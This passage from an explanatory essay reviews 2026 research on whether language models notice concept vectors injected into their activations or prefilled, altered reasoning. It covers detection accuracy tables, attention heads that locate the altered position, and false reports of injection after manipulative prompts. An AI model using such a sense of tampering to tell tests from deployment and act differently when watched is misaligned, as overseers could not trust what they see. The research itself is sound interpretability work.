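| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Injecting random vectors of the same size gave scores below that, and writing the concept's word into the text instead of injecting the concept also gave low scores. The researchers chose concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so the figures are probably too high for concepts in general. The results also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the unaltered runs.

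Zou and colleagues then traced how information about the altered position reaches the answer. In each model, one or two attention heads at the last position of the prompt attended more strongly to the token just after the altered one. When they redirected these heads to a different candidate, the model most often named that candidate, though less reliably in Gemma. A second group of 32 heads in lower layers influenced whether the model reported any change. This is unusually direct evidence that a later position can use a trace of altered activations to answer a question about them.

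A detector of this kind might still respond to anything odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) compared injections with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection after these prompts, even though nobody had altered their activations. When the researchers added a third answer option, that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

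Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense, in which a model represents its own states as such. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector got too long. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim strong introspection either, but they reply that a manipulated prompt also changes the activations, so a model that confuses a manipulated prompt with directly altered activations may have access to its states and misidentify only the cause.

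This dispute matters less for whether activations serve as hidden state than for whether models introspect, because even a simple detector of oddities at a later position would have to read what earlier positions stored. But the dispute does limit what one can conclude from a "yes", which may mean only that something earlier was unusual.

### Ordinary use

Injection puts a model into a state that the text would not have produced and that the model never encountered in training. The ability to notice such a state could be a by-product of another ability, such as tracking whether a word was expected. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

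*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports an even weaker result for a vector that represents pain. The vector changed a model's behaviour, but without training to name it, the model reported it no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. Researchers could still detect the vector in the activations where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error.

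Prefilled replies are closer to ordinary use, since users do write them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered the written reasoning of several models. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished altered from unaltered reasoning with 67.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With the prompt that worked best, it noticed 95% of the alterations. But the text itself had changed, so the model might have noticed words it would not normally write, without using anything it had computed earlier.

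G. and Lindsey found a subtler sign that appears without an injection or a question. They measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model's predictions had lower entropy when it read its own replies than when it read the others'. The difference was absent in models with about two billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. It comes partly from a signal inside the network that represents how surprising the latest token was, given the model's earlier predictions. Changing this signal changed the entropy of the next prediction.

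Models seem to track how well the text matches their predictions, even when they aren't asked to. But according to G. and Lindsey, models use a different mechanism to report whether a reply was prefilled, and it runs only just before they answer.

vgel and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their injections, namely that keys and values function as "a persistent hidden state within a conversation". They add that a service can recompute the cache without making any difference to the model. That is true of a normal conversation, but not of their experiment. If a server deleted the cache after the first message and rebuilt it from the transcript, the injected concept would be gone, and the model would answer as if nobody had injected anything.
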